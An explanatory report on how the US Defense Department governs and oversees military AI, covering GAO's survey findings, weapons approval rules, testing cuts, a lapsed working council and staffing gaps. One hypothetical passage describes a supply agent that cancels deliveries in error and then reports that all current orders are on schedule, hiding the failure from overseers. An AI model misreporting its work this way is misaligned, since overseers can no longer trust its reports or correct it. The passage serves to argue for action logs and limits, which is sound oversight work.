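The directive's central rule is that a weapon's design must allow its commanders and operators to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when it uses force. Basumallik and colleagues, citing Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, explain that this does not require manual control. A person might assess an area and decide to launch the weapon, which could then operate autonomously.

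The vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering must normally approve an autonomous weapon before formal development. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment takes the place of the under secretary for research and engineering. Semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected, do not need these approvals, even if their software finds and ranks possible targets. The two target recognition projects that NPR pictured could therefore be weapons and never go before these officials, but the directive's clause on the AI Ethical Principles would still apply to them.

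In cases of "urgent military need", any of the officials responsible for approval can ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the review. Congress has asked for more and more information about how DOD uses the directive, as Basumallik and colleagues recount:

- The fiscal 2024 act requires DOD to brief the congressional defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive and to explain why.
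- The fiscal 2025 act requires yearly reports, until the end of 2029, on the lethal autonomous weapons that DOD approves and deploys.
- Section 1061 of the fiscal 2026 act requires written notice within 30 days of any waiver. The notice must be unclassified, describe the weapon, give the reason and state how long DOD expects the waiver to last. DOD may add a classified annex.

Through these reporting duties, Congress learns about exceptions and approvals. It would not learn that a semi-autonomous target recognition project had no requirement on training data, because such a project needs neither senior approval nor a waiver.

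A weapon that receives a waiver still needs a legal review, which DOD policy requires for all weapons, with or without AI. Military lawyers assess whether the weapon would by its nature cause needless suffering, whether it is inherently indiscriminate (impossible to aim at a military target with reasonable accuracy), and whether a treaty or other rule specifically bans it. For a missile with target recognition, the answer to the second question depends partly on error rates where DOD plans to use it. A table like the one in the drone example would give the lawyers much better evidence than a general assurance of reliability.

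A lawful weapon can still fall short of the principles. Lawyers could approve a missile that performs well in tests even if its contractor kept poor records of the training images, because the law of war does not require such records. A team could also write every principle into its requirements and still produce a weapon that lawyers or senior officials reject.

The framework for assessing AI models that Congress ordered in the fiscal 2026 act could eventually give weapons and other projects some common requirements. It is not due until June 2027, and DOD has until January 2028 to assess its major AI systems. Basumallik and colleagues point out that "major" covers only systems with at least 500 users a year inside DOD and excludes those still in research or testing. A target recognition program that forty drone operators use in combat would not count as major, and neither would most early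 prototypes. It is unclear how far the framework will apply to such systems.

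## Oversight, risk identification and monitoring after deployment

Someone has to check that a system meets its requirements, and keep checking after deployment, because people may use it in conditions that the requirements' writers did not expect. GAO's survey covered four such safeguards separately: oversight bodies, oversight activities, identification of operational risks, and continuous monitoring of a system's outputs after deployment. The ten officials answered most favourably about oversight bodies, which are the weakest evidence of the four that anyone has examined a system.

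### What each safeguard can catch

An oversight body is a group with authority over a project, such as a board of senior officers who approve its use. An oversight activity is a check, such as an audit of training records or a review of test results. To identify operational risks, a team lists the ways its system could go wrong in the field. Continuous monitoring means recording what a system produces in use and comparing it with what happened.

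The invented drone project from the previous section, in which software flags armoured vehicles for an analyst, shows how these safeguards differ:

| Safeguard | What it could catch | What it would probably miss | Survey result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight body | A plan to connect the alerts to a weapon, which needs a decision from someone senior to the project | Anything that nobody brings to the board | Nine had set one up in guidance, or begun to |
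| Oversight activity | Training records that the contractor promised and never kept | Problems that start after the review | Seven had taken steps to set some up in guidance |
| Risk identification | Poor performance in woodland, while the team can still do something about it | Failures that nobody imagined | Six had identified risks, four had not |
| Continuous monitoring | A fall in accuracy, whatever the cause | Failures that leave no trace in the recorded data | Seven expected it, three did not know |

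EconoTimes reports these counts. GAO's AI accountability framework also treats governance and monitoring as separate principles, alongside data and performance. DOD's 2023 strategy includes all four, as GAO noted when it closed an earlier recommendation.

The totals show that some projects had one safeguard but lacked another that it depends on. At least two of the nine components that had or planned an oversight body had taken no steps to set up oversight activities. At least one official expected monitoring on a project whose office had identified no operational risks, so the people monitoring it may have no list of failures to look for.

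### Oversight in guidance

According to Bot Mutiny, the results on oversight bodies and activities describe what components had put into guidance "to varying degrees". A board that meets monthly under a signed policy would count, but apparently a draft policy to create one next year would too.

A board named in guidance can stop a bad system only if someone appoints its members and calls a meeting, and the members can see the test results, including classified ones, and withhold approval or money. A rule must also require projects to come before the board, because one that only gives advice on request will mostly hear from careful managers. If any of these conditions is missing, the component can truthfully report an oversight body that has never reviewed anything. DOD's working council, which coordinates but doesn't approve systems, stopped meeting for months, and a review board could do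 the same.

Oversight activities are better evidence than the existence of oversight bodies, but an audit that is required by policy and has not yet been carried out has not identified any problems. The most useful evidence would be how many projects a board has reviewed and how many it has sent back. If a board has approved every project, the projects may all have been good, or the board may not be reviewing them critically.

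The Pathway set a more demanding goal for governance, which DefenseScoop describes as continuous oversight of DOD's use of AI and a way for users and developers to report potential concerns. The reporting channel matters because users often notice problems long before a board does. An analyst may dismiss forty false alerts in one shift, but a board will learn of the problem only if the analyst knows whom to tell.

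### Identified risks

NPR reports that six of the ten officials said their teams had "identified risk(s)" in using their projects operationally, and then introduces the tenets as a way to address such risks. The four officials whose offices had identified none are more worrying than the six, because any system that people use in war carries risks, and a team that has found some has done part of its job.

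Those four may not have looked for risks, or they may have looked and found none, which would be surprising for almost any military system. A team with an early prototype may not yet know where anyone will use it, which makes a proper search difficult. DOD does have a toolkit for this. According to Johnson (2025), DOD's chief of Responsible AI, its "SHIELD" assessment helps teams identify risks and then find tools for dealing with them.

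Even among the six, one team may have redesigned its system after finding a serious weakness, while another may have recorded the weakness but made no changes.

### Why "don't know" differs from "no"

Seven of the ten officials expected their system to be monitored after deployment, and the other three did not rule it out. Those seven answers are partly forecasts because some of the projects were at an early stage.

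A "no" would have been a decision, possibly a sound one, and a senior officer could have asked for the reasons and overruled it. For example, the outputs of a missile that sends nothing back after launch cannot be monitored continuously, so its makers have to rely on tests and on records from the aircraft that fired it. "Don't know" may mean that nobody has decided, or that the unit receiving the system has a plan the builders have not seen.

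If nobody decides whether to monitor a system after deployment, it can go unmonitored by default. Monitoring a drone's software takes storage on board, bandwidth to send samples back, a contract that lets DOD use the data, and a person with time to study it. The builders have to provide much of this before deployment. For example, if software that detects vehicles deletes every image that did not trigger an alert, nobody can later count the vehicles it missed.

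"Don't know" would be more serious for a weapon under Directive 3000.09, since the directive makes monitoring a standing rule.

### A recognition model meets new camouflage

In its review of federal AI purchases, GAO listed the concern that a model's performance may degrade over time and make its outputs unreliable. The model itself does not have to change for this to happen. Developers usually fix a recognition model before they field it, and then the world around it changes. With camouflage, the failure could develop like this:

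1. In training, a program adjusts the model's internal numbers, often millions of them, until its answers match the labels on example images. No engineer writes a rule for what a tank looks like. The model may come to depend on the straight edge of the hull, the shadow beside it or a certain shade of paint, and its developers can't easily tell which.
2. The model passes its tests. The test images show vehicles with the same paint and netting as the training images.
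3. The enemy issues new netting that breaks up the outline of the hull.
4. The model gives the covered vehicles low scores, so the software sends no alert. It reports no fault either, because every part of it is working as designed.
5. The analyst sees fewer alerts and may conclude that the enemy has moved away.

False alarms would be easier to notice than missed vehicles, since each one appears on the analyst's screen. A missed vehicle produces no alert, so someone has to compare the alerts with another source of information to find it.

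Suppose the drone's software finds 95% of vehicles in the desert by day. The enemy then puts the new netting on a quarter of its vehicles, and the software finds only 30% of those. Its overall detection rate falls to about 79%. Suppose also that ground patrols independently confirm 20 vehicles a week in places the drone has searched. At the old rate, the software would miss about one of the 20, and it would miss four or more by chance in only about one week in sixty. If the monitoring team investigates whenever the software misses four or more, it has a 64% chance of noticing the drop in the first week and an 87% chance by the end of the second. The team can then suspend the software's approval for desert use, collect images of the new netting, and have the contractor retrain and retest the model.

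New camouflage can defeat older sensors too, and armies have always had to adapt. But an engineer can read a hand-written detection rule and often predict what will defeat it, whereas the surest way to find out what will defeat a trained model is to test it. *DOD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers realistic testing of AI-enabled systems, states that AI models commonly have "high but difficult-to-anticipate dependencies" on their operating conditions.

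To address this, the manual calls for independent test data that developers never see, including examples unlike the training data. Testers should add to the data over time and keep testing after the system enters service. Including unusual netting might expose the weakness before the drone flies. But testers can only include netting they have seen or thought of, so the unit still needs monitoring to detect what the enemy invents later.

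### An agent that takes actions

In the drone example, a person can judge the recognition software's output before anyone acts on it. An AI agent carries out steps itself, so a person who checks the result afterwards may be too late to prevent a mistake.

A hypothetical AI agent keeps an army brigade supplied with spare parts. It can read stock reports, place orders and reroute deliveries. One report lists a depot's stock under an outdated part number, and the agent wrongly treats the depot as full. It cancels the depot's deliveries and sends the trucks to another unit. It then writes a summary stating that all current orders are on schedule, which is true because it has cancelled the others. Anyone who monitors only the summaries will not notice the problem until vehicles start breaking down.

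Errors also accumulate over a long task. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it has about a 61% chance of completing 50 steps without a mistake. It may correct some of its mistakes, but it may also base later steps on others.

Monitoring an agent therefore has to cover its actions. The unit needs a record of each order and cancellation, and of the information behind it, stored where the agent cannot alter it. For steps that are hard to undo, a person can give approval first, or a separate program can block anything outside set limits. The Department of Defense's (2025) guidebook on testing autonomous systems lists "runtime assurance", which includes such automatic limits, alongside continuous and adversarial testing. An official who answered "yes" to GAO's question about outputs could have meant any of these measures, or only that a person reads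 the summaries.

### Independent testing

The bodies and activities in GAO's survey belong to the components themselves. Self-oversight has advantages because a component's own reviewers know the mission, can often see the classified data and can act quickly. But they may work for the commander who wants the system soon.

Operational testing, in which troops try a system under realistic conditions, is more independent because each service has a test agency outside the office that manages the purchase. The Pentagon's Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees the testing of selected programmes. According to a letter from lawmakers (Office of Senator Warren, 2026), Congress created the office in 1983 after scandals over the M16 rifle and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun, and it reports directly to both the Secretary of Defense and Congress.

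The manual requires operational testers to use an evaluation of all five AI Ethical Principles when judging whether an AI system is effective and suitable. One of the four projects without aligned requirements could therefore still face questions about the principles during operational testing.

The test office now has far fewer people to ensure this happens. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered a reorganisation that cut its authorised civilian positions from 126 to 30. The number had risen to 45 by January 2026, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), published on June 30. The office's oversight list fell from 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, but even with 45 positions, programmes per civilian position rose from about two to nearly four. Staff told GAO that they had to cover more programmes, unfamiliar fields, or both.

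Coverage is lowest among projects on the "middle tier of acquisition", a fast-track route that skips some of the usual steps in buying a weapon. Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the test office was overseeing 15 of roughly 110 such projects, about 14%, in February 2026. The office's staff worried that the services could use the route to avoid legally required tests. GAO identified a higher risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented shortfalls, but no confirmed cases.

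The 2025 cuts probably explain only part of the gap that Defense News attributes to them. Congress had already given the office $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more fast-track programmes, so coverage was presumably limited before then. These programmes also fall outside the office's formal mandate.

### How far the comparison applies to AI

The 14% is not an estimate of how many AI projects get independent testing, because the 110 efforts include weapons of all kinds, some of which may contain no AI, while many of DOD's 378 known AI use cases are probably not weapons programmes. A programme missing from the list may still be tested, since under the manual the services' own test agencies are to follow its procedures for AI systems on any purchasing route. The 15 may also be among the largest or riskiest of the 110, in which case the office covers more of the risk than the percentage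 suggests.

The comparison is more useful as a warning about relying on outsiders to compensate for weak internal oversight. If a component's board never meets and the project is on the fast track, the test office probably isn't reviewing it either. Even if it were, its work would not replace monitoring, because testers examine a system at intervals and the enemy can change its camouflage netting the week after they leave.

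The reorganisation also affected AI more directly by eliminating the test office's directorate for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies. The directorate's acting head had been one of the sponsors of the research in *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML, Autonomous, and Evolving Systems* (Freeman and Kerr, 2024) on how to test AI and other systems that keep changing. Someone else in the office may have taken over the work, but the office now has fewer people to do it.

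The December 2024 manual focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, as target recognition software typically does. It excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning until test procedures for them mature. Most current AI agents run on language models, which are generative AI, so the manual has no procedures for testing these agents. Components that field them depend even more on their own reviews and monitoring.

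## The working council's pause and the difficulties components reported

The Responsible AI Working Council is DOD's forum for components to borrow reviews and monitoring from each other, which can save a lot of work compared with building their own. The council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four components told GAO that during this pause they ran into problems that "would have benefited from collaboration", as Bot Mutiny quotes the report. GAO concluded that the council could lapse again because it has no charter, and recommended that the CDAO issue one.

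Officials from the CDAO's office acknowledged the pause, so there is little doubt that it happened, but the harm it did is much harder to establish.

### What the council is for

Hicks set up the council in May 2021 as an "initial" working body. The Department of Defense memorandum gave seats to the three military departments (Army, Navy and Air Force), the Joint Staff, Special Operations Command and 13 central offices, including those of the general counsel, the inspector general and six under secretaries. The Joint Staff supports the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officer.

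Most of the 18 seats therefore went to offices that write policy, manage money or check other people's work. The Marine Corps and Space Force were presumably represented by the Navy and Air Force departments. Four of the ten components GAO later surveyed were not on the list: the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency and Cyber Command. The memorandum did allow for extra members.

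The council's first jobs were to draft the Pathway, a framework for developing people with the right skills, and a report on how to build Responsible AI into purchasing requirements. The report was due in late September 2021. Nearly four years later, four officials told GAO that their projects' requirements did not align with the tenets.

In the Pathway, DOD made the council, originally a drafting group, permanent and gave it a different job. Each member organisation's Responsible AI lead would report progress and obstacles to the council, which would report to a governing council run by the CDAO. The governing council could refer obstacles to the deputy secretary if necessary. It operates at four-star level, the rank of the most senior generals and admirals, and replaced a three-star group, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon elevates key AI governance body*. On paper, a colonel who could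 not get an answer from another office could escalate the problem to someone with the authority to require one.

In June 2022, the Department of Defense also wrote in the Pathway that the council should "formalize its role through a charter" approved by the CDAO. More than four years later, in October 2026, GAO made the same step its first recommendation.

### Why the meetings stopped

CDAO officials told GAO that other priorities had taken precedence, including work on a toolkit for generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code. This is believable because the office had few people working on Responsible AI, but it doesn't fully explain such a long gap. The office could probably have organized and followed up on a two-hour meeting every few months while writing the toolkit, and might have wanted the members' comments on the draft.

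Perhaps nobody ever decided to suspend the council. When no document sets the date of the next meeting, officials can put it off a month at a time without breaking any rule.

Earlier in 2024, the CDAO had shown it could bring much of the department together. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's…* (2024) describes a separate working group that tracks progress on the 2023 AI strategy. It met on March 28 and again seven weeks later, with people from 44 DOD organisations. That group had written guidance and was expected to report annually to the CDAO Council, a senior body. The lack of such a deadline may have hurt the Responsible AI council, though the strategy was also new and probably got more attention from senior leaders.

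### What the components ran into

Joint Staff officials told GAO that they had trouble coordinating work under the Pathway. Many of its tasks are too broad for one office. For example, the Pathway asks the CDAO to work with the military departments' Responsible AI leads, the policy under secretary's office and the general counsel's office to explore whether combat systems need a special review against the AI Ethical Principles. Other tasks must be done in order. The CDAO develops metrics for Responsible AI adoption, and each component then uses those to develop its own.

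An official who leads such a task can ask other offices for a decision but usually can't order them to make one. At a council meeting, an office that won't cooperate has to say so in front of the others. Without meetings, the official has to pursue each office separately.

Air Force officials said they were building their own governance structure and had difficulty getting practices from other components. Suppose the Air Force wanted to decide which AI projects must go before a review board, and the Navy had already tried a rule based on cost and found that it missed cheap but dangerous software. The Air Force could learn this in ten minutes at a council meeting. Without the meeting, someone in the Air Force would have to know that the Navy had tried such a rule, find the person who wrote it and persuade them to discuss a failure. The council's 18 members make 153 possible pairs, so much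 useful experience could go unshared if members had to contact each other individually.

These four components are a different group from the four whose projects had requirements out of line with the tenets. The Joint Staff was not among the ten components surveyed, so at most three components could belong to both groups, and GAO's "four components" are not four of those ten.

### GAO's argument for a charter

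GAO's reasoning has roughly five steps:

1. Components carry out the Responsible AI guidance separately.
2. They meet similar problems when they do so.
3. The council is where they can discuss and resolve those problems.
4. The council has no charter setting out its roles, its responsibilities or how often it meets.
5. It is therefore "at risk of lapsing again", which would leave components to deal with the problems alone.

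The first and fourth steps are easy to check because the Pathway makes the components responsible for carrying out the guidance, and an auditor can ask to see a charter. The second step is plausible because any component that buys commercial AI could share the Air Force's complaint about opaque vendor models.

The third step is weaker because DOD's documents establish what the council is supposed to do, not whether it has done so. The council's best-known product, the Pathway, was late. A log of the problems members raised before late 2024, and what happened to each, would be much better evidence that the council solves problems.

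CDAO officials attributed the pause to other work. The council had existed without a charter for more than three years before it stopped meeting, so the lack of one clearly doesn't make a lapse inevitable. But GAO claims only that there is a risk, which seems right because the council has already lapsed once, restarted without a charter, and still has no written rule that would make a second lapse harder.

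### Whether meetings would have made a difference

Nobody can observe what would have happened if the council had kept meeting. The officials who spoke to GAO were in a good position to judge, but saying that a problem "would have benefited from collaboration" is a weak claim, because it is true of almost any problem in a large organisation.

A staff shortage could also explain the reported difficulties. If CDAO staff were too busy to run the council, they were probably also too busy to answer components' questions directly, and the Air Force might have struggled even if the council had met every month. The pause also spanned the January 2025 change of administration, when new appointees were replacing many of the officials who could have settled disagreements.

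The Responsible AI leads' lists of significant barriers could help to separate these explanations. The Pathway required the leads to send the CDAO a list within six months and update it every year, so there should be lists from around December 2022, 2023 and 2024. If the Joint Staff reported the same trouble with coordination in 2023, the pause can't have started it.

The dates on which offices finished their Pathway tasks would also help show whether the pause caused the difficulties. If it did, tasks that need several components should have slowed down more than tasks one office can do alone. For example, if offices had finished six shared and six solo tasks in the nine months before the pause, then two shared and five solo tasks during it, that would suggest the council's pause was responsible. If both kinds had fallen from six to three, a lack of staff or the change of administration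 would be a better explanation. With so few tasks, either pattern could also arise by chance, so the comparison would be weak evidence at best.

GAO's survey can't show whether the pause caused the difficulties components reported. At least seven of the survey's nine weeks fell within the pause, and there is no comparable survey from a time when the council was meeting. Some of the gaps it found may also be older than the pause. For example, the team on a project that began in 2023 could have written the requirements while the council was still active.

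The pause probably did some harm, mainly to tasks that several offices had to do together, but it is unlikely to explain much of the unevenness among the ten projects. Their components had always had to find their own people and money for this work, and a few more council meetings would not have changed that.

### What a charter would fix

GAO wants the CDAO to define the council's roles, responsibilities and meeting frequency. NPR's description of the council as "the office charged with overseeing AI regulation" is misleading, because the council is a forum of representatives and does not regulate anything.

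If a charter had required quarterly meetings, the council would have missed two or three by the spring of 2025, and any member could have pointed to the breach. Instead, GAO reported the pause almost two years after it began.

The roles need more thought, because someone has to be able to call a meeting when the CDAO's staff are busy. The intelligence agencies and Cyber Command should probably have seats if they don't already, since they are among the components trying to apply the guidance. The charter also has to set out where the council sends problems it can't solve. The Pathway's route to the deputy secretary predates the 2025 reorganisation, so it may need updating.

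The department's other AI offices are changing too. Soldier Systems (2026) published an announcement from a Super Intelligence Office, which supports the Maven Smart System and is responsible for putting AI tools "in the hands of warfighters at speed and scale." That responsibility would make the office an obvious member of the council.

A charter would not give the CDAO more staff or make busy people take part. The council could meet four times a year as required and hear updates without solving any problems. To guard against that, the charter could require a running list of the problems members raise, with the person responsible and a deadline for each.

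None of this would take much effort. Under the Pathway, the CDAO can approve the charter without the rest of the department's agreement. A GAO representative told NPR that DOD had accepted the recommendation but had not carried it out by October 22. GAO had published it only eight days earlier, so the delay since June 2022 better indicates how much priority the charter has had.

### Earlier findings about unclear roles

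GAO had raised a broader version of the problem in a 2022 report, which found that DOD organisations worked together on AI through formal and informal groups but had only partly adopted the practices that make such groups work well. Officials said at the time that they were already developing guidance on who was responsible for what. DOD has since satisfied GAO on six of the report's seven recommendations, largely by producing strategies, plans and a common list of terms. The recommendation on roles in collaboration is still open.

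This recommendation is probably the hardest of the seven to carry out, because the services and the central offices have to agree on who leads and who follows. GAO has now suggested that Congress consider ordering DOD to implement it, along with older recommendations on the AI workforce. The CDAO could issue the council's charter before this is done, but members might then come to meetings unsure what they can commit their organisations to.

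The DOD Inspector General's evaluation shows how slowly the department settles such questions. The deputy secretary had ordered a directive defining the CDAO's role by June 1, 2022, but two years later it was still a draft. Officials blamed the amount of coordination it needed and a shortage of people to publish policy. The Inspector General also identified more than 60 documents still assigned to the four organisations that had merged to form the CDAO's office. The new drafts cancelled or absorbed only six of them, so someone in a component who looked up which office was in charge of a rule could easily find one that no longer existed.

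DOD finally issued the directive in November 2024, around the time the council stopped meeting. A charter for the parent office evidently did not keep the council going, but a charter for the council itself might work better.

In its September 2024 reply to the draft evaluation, the CDAO's office asked the Inspector General to write that, because of DOD's "organizationally siloed structure", the department might not be using AI "uniformly across Components". The Inspector General declined because it had gathered no evidence on this. GAO's survey has since found related unevenness in how components apply the Responsible AI guidance. The working council was one of the few means the CDAO's office had of getting officials to talk across any such silos, and it stopped meeting within a few months of the reply.

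## The shared resources, tools and staff that components lacked

Six of the ten components surveyed said that shared resources and practices would help them apply the principles. Officials wanted more access to expertise on the department's guidelines, or to staff who knew them, according to NPR. Bot Mutiny writes that the Marine Corps reported that Responsible AI tools were unavailable in the classified environment, and the Air Force reported that companies' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics.

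DOD has material to share, including two toolkits. Components differ in whether they can access it and whether they have staff with the time and knowledge to use it.

### What a team does with the toolkits

The CDAO's main tool is DOD's *Responsible AI Toolkit* (2023), a website it announced in November 2023 as a key product of the Pathway. The site provides questions for each stage of a project and tools that help a team answer them. Managers, engineers, contract staff, lawyers and the system's eventual users can all work on the same assessment.

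DOD calls the assessment SHIELD, after its six steps. DOD's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle* lists them as setting foundations, "honing operationalizations" (roughly, making general aims specific), improving and innovating, evaluating status, logging for traceability, and detecting problems through continuous monitoring. During these steps, the team writes short factual descriptions of risks, called "statements of concern", and plans how to reduce each risk. A companion guide, the Defense AI Guide on Risk, helps the team think of risks it might have missed.

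An engineer on the team behind the invented drone software might work through the site's risk guide, notice that nearly all the training images come from deserts, and write a statement of concern that the software may miss vehicles in woodland. The team could then use one of the site's tools to compare error rates across types of terrain, and find that the software detects only 40% of vehicles among trees. It could switch off alerts over woodland and record the reason, so that a new commander who asks two years later why the drone sends no alerts there can find the answer.

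This is useful work, but the toolkit is a self-evaluation that a team can skip or answer carelessly. DOD states that the risk guide's questions are not "go/no-go criteria", so bad answers don't stop a project. Many of the listed tools are open-source programs that the department offers only as illustrations, and DOD warns on the site that staff must still go through the normal approval process before using them. The drone team could find the right program on an official list and still not be allowed to install it.

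A second toolkit covers generative AI systems, which the December 2024 testing manual leaves out. The CDAO launched it publicly on 11 December 2024 to help project leaders follow a department memo on the technology's risks, according to *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024).

The working council's pause continued for about eight months after this toolkit launched, which makes the toolkit a weaker excuse for the pause. Staff presumably kept improving the toolkit, but that would hardly have taken all their time. EconoTimes reports that GAO also linked the pause to a government-wide effort on AI risk management.

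The original toolkit now appears under several names. One CDAO page still calls it the "Responsible AI Toolkit" and offers help with "potential risks and ethical considerations". Another CDAO page, with almost the same text, calls it the "AI Assurance Toolkit" and mentions only the risks. A third version expands RAI as "Reliable Artificial Intelligence". All three still refer to the AI Ethical Principles, so the change may be mostly branding, but it makes the toolkit harder to find for officials who search for the terms used in the 2021 memorandum.

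### Getting software onto a classified network

The Marine Corps' complaint fits what the CDAO says about access. DOD sorts cloud systems by "impact level." Level 2 is for public and other low-risk information, level 5 is for sensitive but unclassified information, and level 6 is for information classified up to Secret. The CDAO lists the toolkit as available only at levels 2 and 5.

Before software runs on a DOD network, a senior official normally has to accept the risk in writing, a decision known as an authority to operate. It applies to a particular system in a particular setting. Officials can reuse evidence from an earlier approval, but they can't simply assume that software that is safe on an unclassified network is safe on a classified one, for several reasons:

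- A hidden flaw could expose war plans or the identity of an intelligence source, so the official may demand more evidence.
- Many programs download code, check for updates or send error reports over the internet. A classified network is closed to the internet, so engineers have to remove or replace those connections and test the program again.
- Someone has to inspect each file for malicious code before moving it across. The CDAO says it will update the toolkit continuously, which would mean repeating the transfer again and again.
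- The people who maintain the software need security clearances and access to the right buildings.

These are good reasons for caution, but the authority-to-operate process can be slow. The Marine Corps' AI implementation plan treats it as a policy obstacle and recommends reforms, according to GovCIO Media's *Marine Corps Embraces AI for Battlefield Edge in New Implementation Plan*.

A team on a classified project can't solve the problem by filling in the unclassified version. An enemy who read an honest statement of concern about the drone would learn to hide its vehicles in woodland. If that weakness is classified, typing it into the website would be a security breach, and an entry vague enough to be safe would be of little use.

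The team has a partial remedy. The assessment questions are public, so somebody could carry a copy to the classified side, and the team could answer them in an ordinary document. It would lose the shared workspace and the links to tools, but it would still have to consider woodland. The lack of tools is therefore a weak excuse for never having looked for risks, though a better one for not having measured them, since a program that tests a model for bias has to run where the model and its data are.

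The obstacle probably matters most for the projects with the highest stakes. Software that plans training courses can usually stay on an unclassified network, while target recognition software often depends on classified images. The CDAO could help by choosing a few of the most useful programs, getting them approved on one classified network, and sharing the evidence with every component that wants to use them, so that ten components would not each have to start from nothing.

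### What a closed model hides

The Air Force has trouble getting information that companies hold. Developers often treat their training data and methods as trade secrets, and restrictions may limit who else can see some of the data.

Traceability is affected most, because testing can't reveal where a company got its images or who labelled them. A project that relies on such a model can't show that it meets this part of the principle unless the company cooperates.

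A buyer can partly check the equitable principle by comparing a model's error rates for different groups of people or types of place, but only for those the testers thought to include. If the testers knew what was in the training data, they would know which groups and places to test.

Reliability tests can also overstate a model's accuracy when they include images it was trained on. Suppose the Air Force tests a vehicle detector on 500 images, 300 of them from a public collection that the company used to train the model. The model finds the vehicle in 99% of the familiar images and 70% of the new ones, for an overall score of 87.4%. In the field, where every image is new, it would find only about 70%. A buyer who doesn't know what the company trained on can't spot the overlap, but can avoid it by testing on fresh images that the company has never had.

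The remaining two principles depend more on the people and equipment around the model. Testers don't need to know how the model was trained to check whether an off switch works or whether operators know when to use it.

Good documentation is often more useful than full access to a model's internal numbers, because engineers usually can't tell from those numbers why the model mistakes a tractor for a tank. CDAO slides from DOD give "data cards" and "model cards" as examples of Responsible AI tools. A data card describes where a dataset came from and how people prepared it, and a model card describes a model's intended uses and known limits. A company could supply both without handing over the model itself.

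Whether it has to depends on the contract. The government usually needs a licence to use a contractor's intellectual property, and the rights it can claim depend partly on who paid for the development, as GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) explains. If DOD funds a new model, it is in a strong position to claim the records. If a company built the model with its own money, DOD generally gets the company's usual commercial terms unless it negotiates for more. A project team could ask for:

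- a data card and a model card for every version, with part of the payment held back until they arrive;
- a right for government auditors to inspect the training records at the company's offices, under a promise of confidentiality, without taking copies;
- a right to test every version on secret images and share the results with other components;
- notice before the company changes the model, and a right to keep the old version until testers have examined the new one.

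The inspection clause is probably the best compromise for traceability, because the company keeps its secrets and DOD can still catch a false data card. It works only if DOD has auditors who understand what they are inspecting.

A company asked for stronger contract terms may raise its price or refuse. One project buying fifty licences has little bargaining power, and a company that wins weak terms from the Navy can offer the same terms to the Army. If components agreed on standard clauses, they could negotiate as one large customer.

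They may need that bargaining power more in the future. Citing Stanford researchers, GAO reports that industry produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024, up from 60% a year earlier. Executive orders in 2025 directed agencies to buy commercial products wherever practicable. GAO also found that, in some cases, companies brought AI capabilities to agencies that had no specific AI requirements. In those cases, the company has usually prepared its sales pitch before the government has decided what records to request.

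### Lessons from purchases

In April 2026, GAO reported that DOD had no system for sharing lessons from AI purchases. A contracting officer who has negotiated a good inspection clause, for example, could save colleagues months of work by passing it on. GAO examined 13 AI purchases at four agencies, including four purchases at DOD, and read 44 contracts and agreements signed between 2018 and 2025. None of the four agencies was systematically collecting lessons from such purchases.

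The White House budget office had told agencies in April 2025 to share such lessons through the common online repository, but DOD still had no rule requiring anyone to record them. GAO recommended that DOD add this requirement to its policy, and DOD agreed.

Four purchases are too few to show how DOD usually buys AI. The lack of a rule would affect every purchase, though, so this finding is much more reliable than an estimate based on the sample. Some teams no doubt keep notes anyway, but the next team may never learn of them once the officer who wrote them moves to another post.

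The common repository would solve only part of DOD's problem. GAO picked the four purchases from a classified list of more than 200 AI activities, and a website for civilian agencies can't hold the details of a classified contract. DOD would need its own collection on a classified network, along with the necessary approvals. It could still remove classified details from many clauses and publish them openly, since a paragraph about data cards rarely reveals a missile's capabilities.

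Officials at the agencies told GAO that they had trouble getting access to experts, such as data scientists, who could evaluate contractors' proposals. This lack of technical help makes good examples more valuable. A contracting officer without such an expert may not know that training data and test images can overlap, but could still copy a clause that guards against it.

DOD has also been slow to produce the department-wide guidance on acquiring AI that GAO found missing in 2023. As of May 2025, the CDAO had drafted a "decision aid framework" that was still under internal review, and GAO considered its recommendation for the guidance only partially addressed.

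### Three people in ten posts

In a fact sheet, the CDAO (2022) described its tools as a way for ordinary staff to write "defensible drafts" of plans for evaluating AI, which would free experts to review and improve plans across many programmes. The CDAO also acknowledged that people with the relevant skills were in short supply. Without enough reviewers, more and more drafts will go unreviewed.

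The Responsible AI Division is the obvious source of those reviewers. A 2023 memo authorised ten posts for this work, including an AI ethicist, but Oliverio reported that the office had filled only three as of February 2026. CDAO officials told GAO that they were "unlikely to fill vacant positions or increase staffing" during the restructuring that followed the office's 2025 move.

The vacancies limit how quickly the division can review projects. If a careful review takes one person a week, and each person works 46 weeks a year, three people would need about two years and nine months to review all 378 known use cases once, while ten people would need about ten months. The work would take longer in practice because the division has other duties and many projects would need a second review after their teams changed something. Three people could still do useful work by concentrating on weapons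 and other high-risk systems, but they could not give every component the access to expertise that officials asked for.

Neither NPR nor Bot Mutiny reports whether the seven empty posts were ever filled. If they were, the division may have lost knowledge that a new hire would take a year or more to rebuild. If not, the plan for supporting components has been understaffed from the start, and the restructuring explains only why the shortage continues.

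GAO's second recommendation is that the CDAO address the division's workforce needs so that DOD can meet its Responsible AI goals. DOD agreed by email. EconoTimes reports that the recommendation is open and has no completion date. DOD's agreement is hard to reconcile with what officials said about hiring, unless they intend to meet the need in some other way. The division could borrow staff from components or pay contractors. But borrowing would take experts from organisations that say they need more of them, and contractors may have a stake in the products they review. Filling the seven authorised posts seems better than either, and the salaries would be a tiny expense for DOD.

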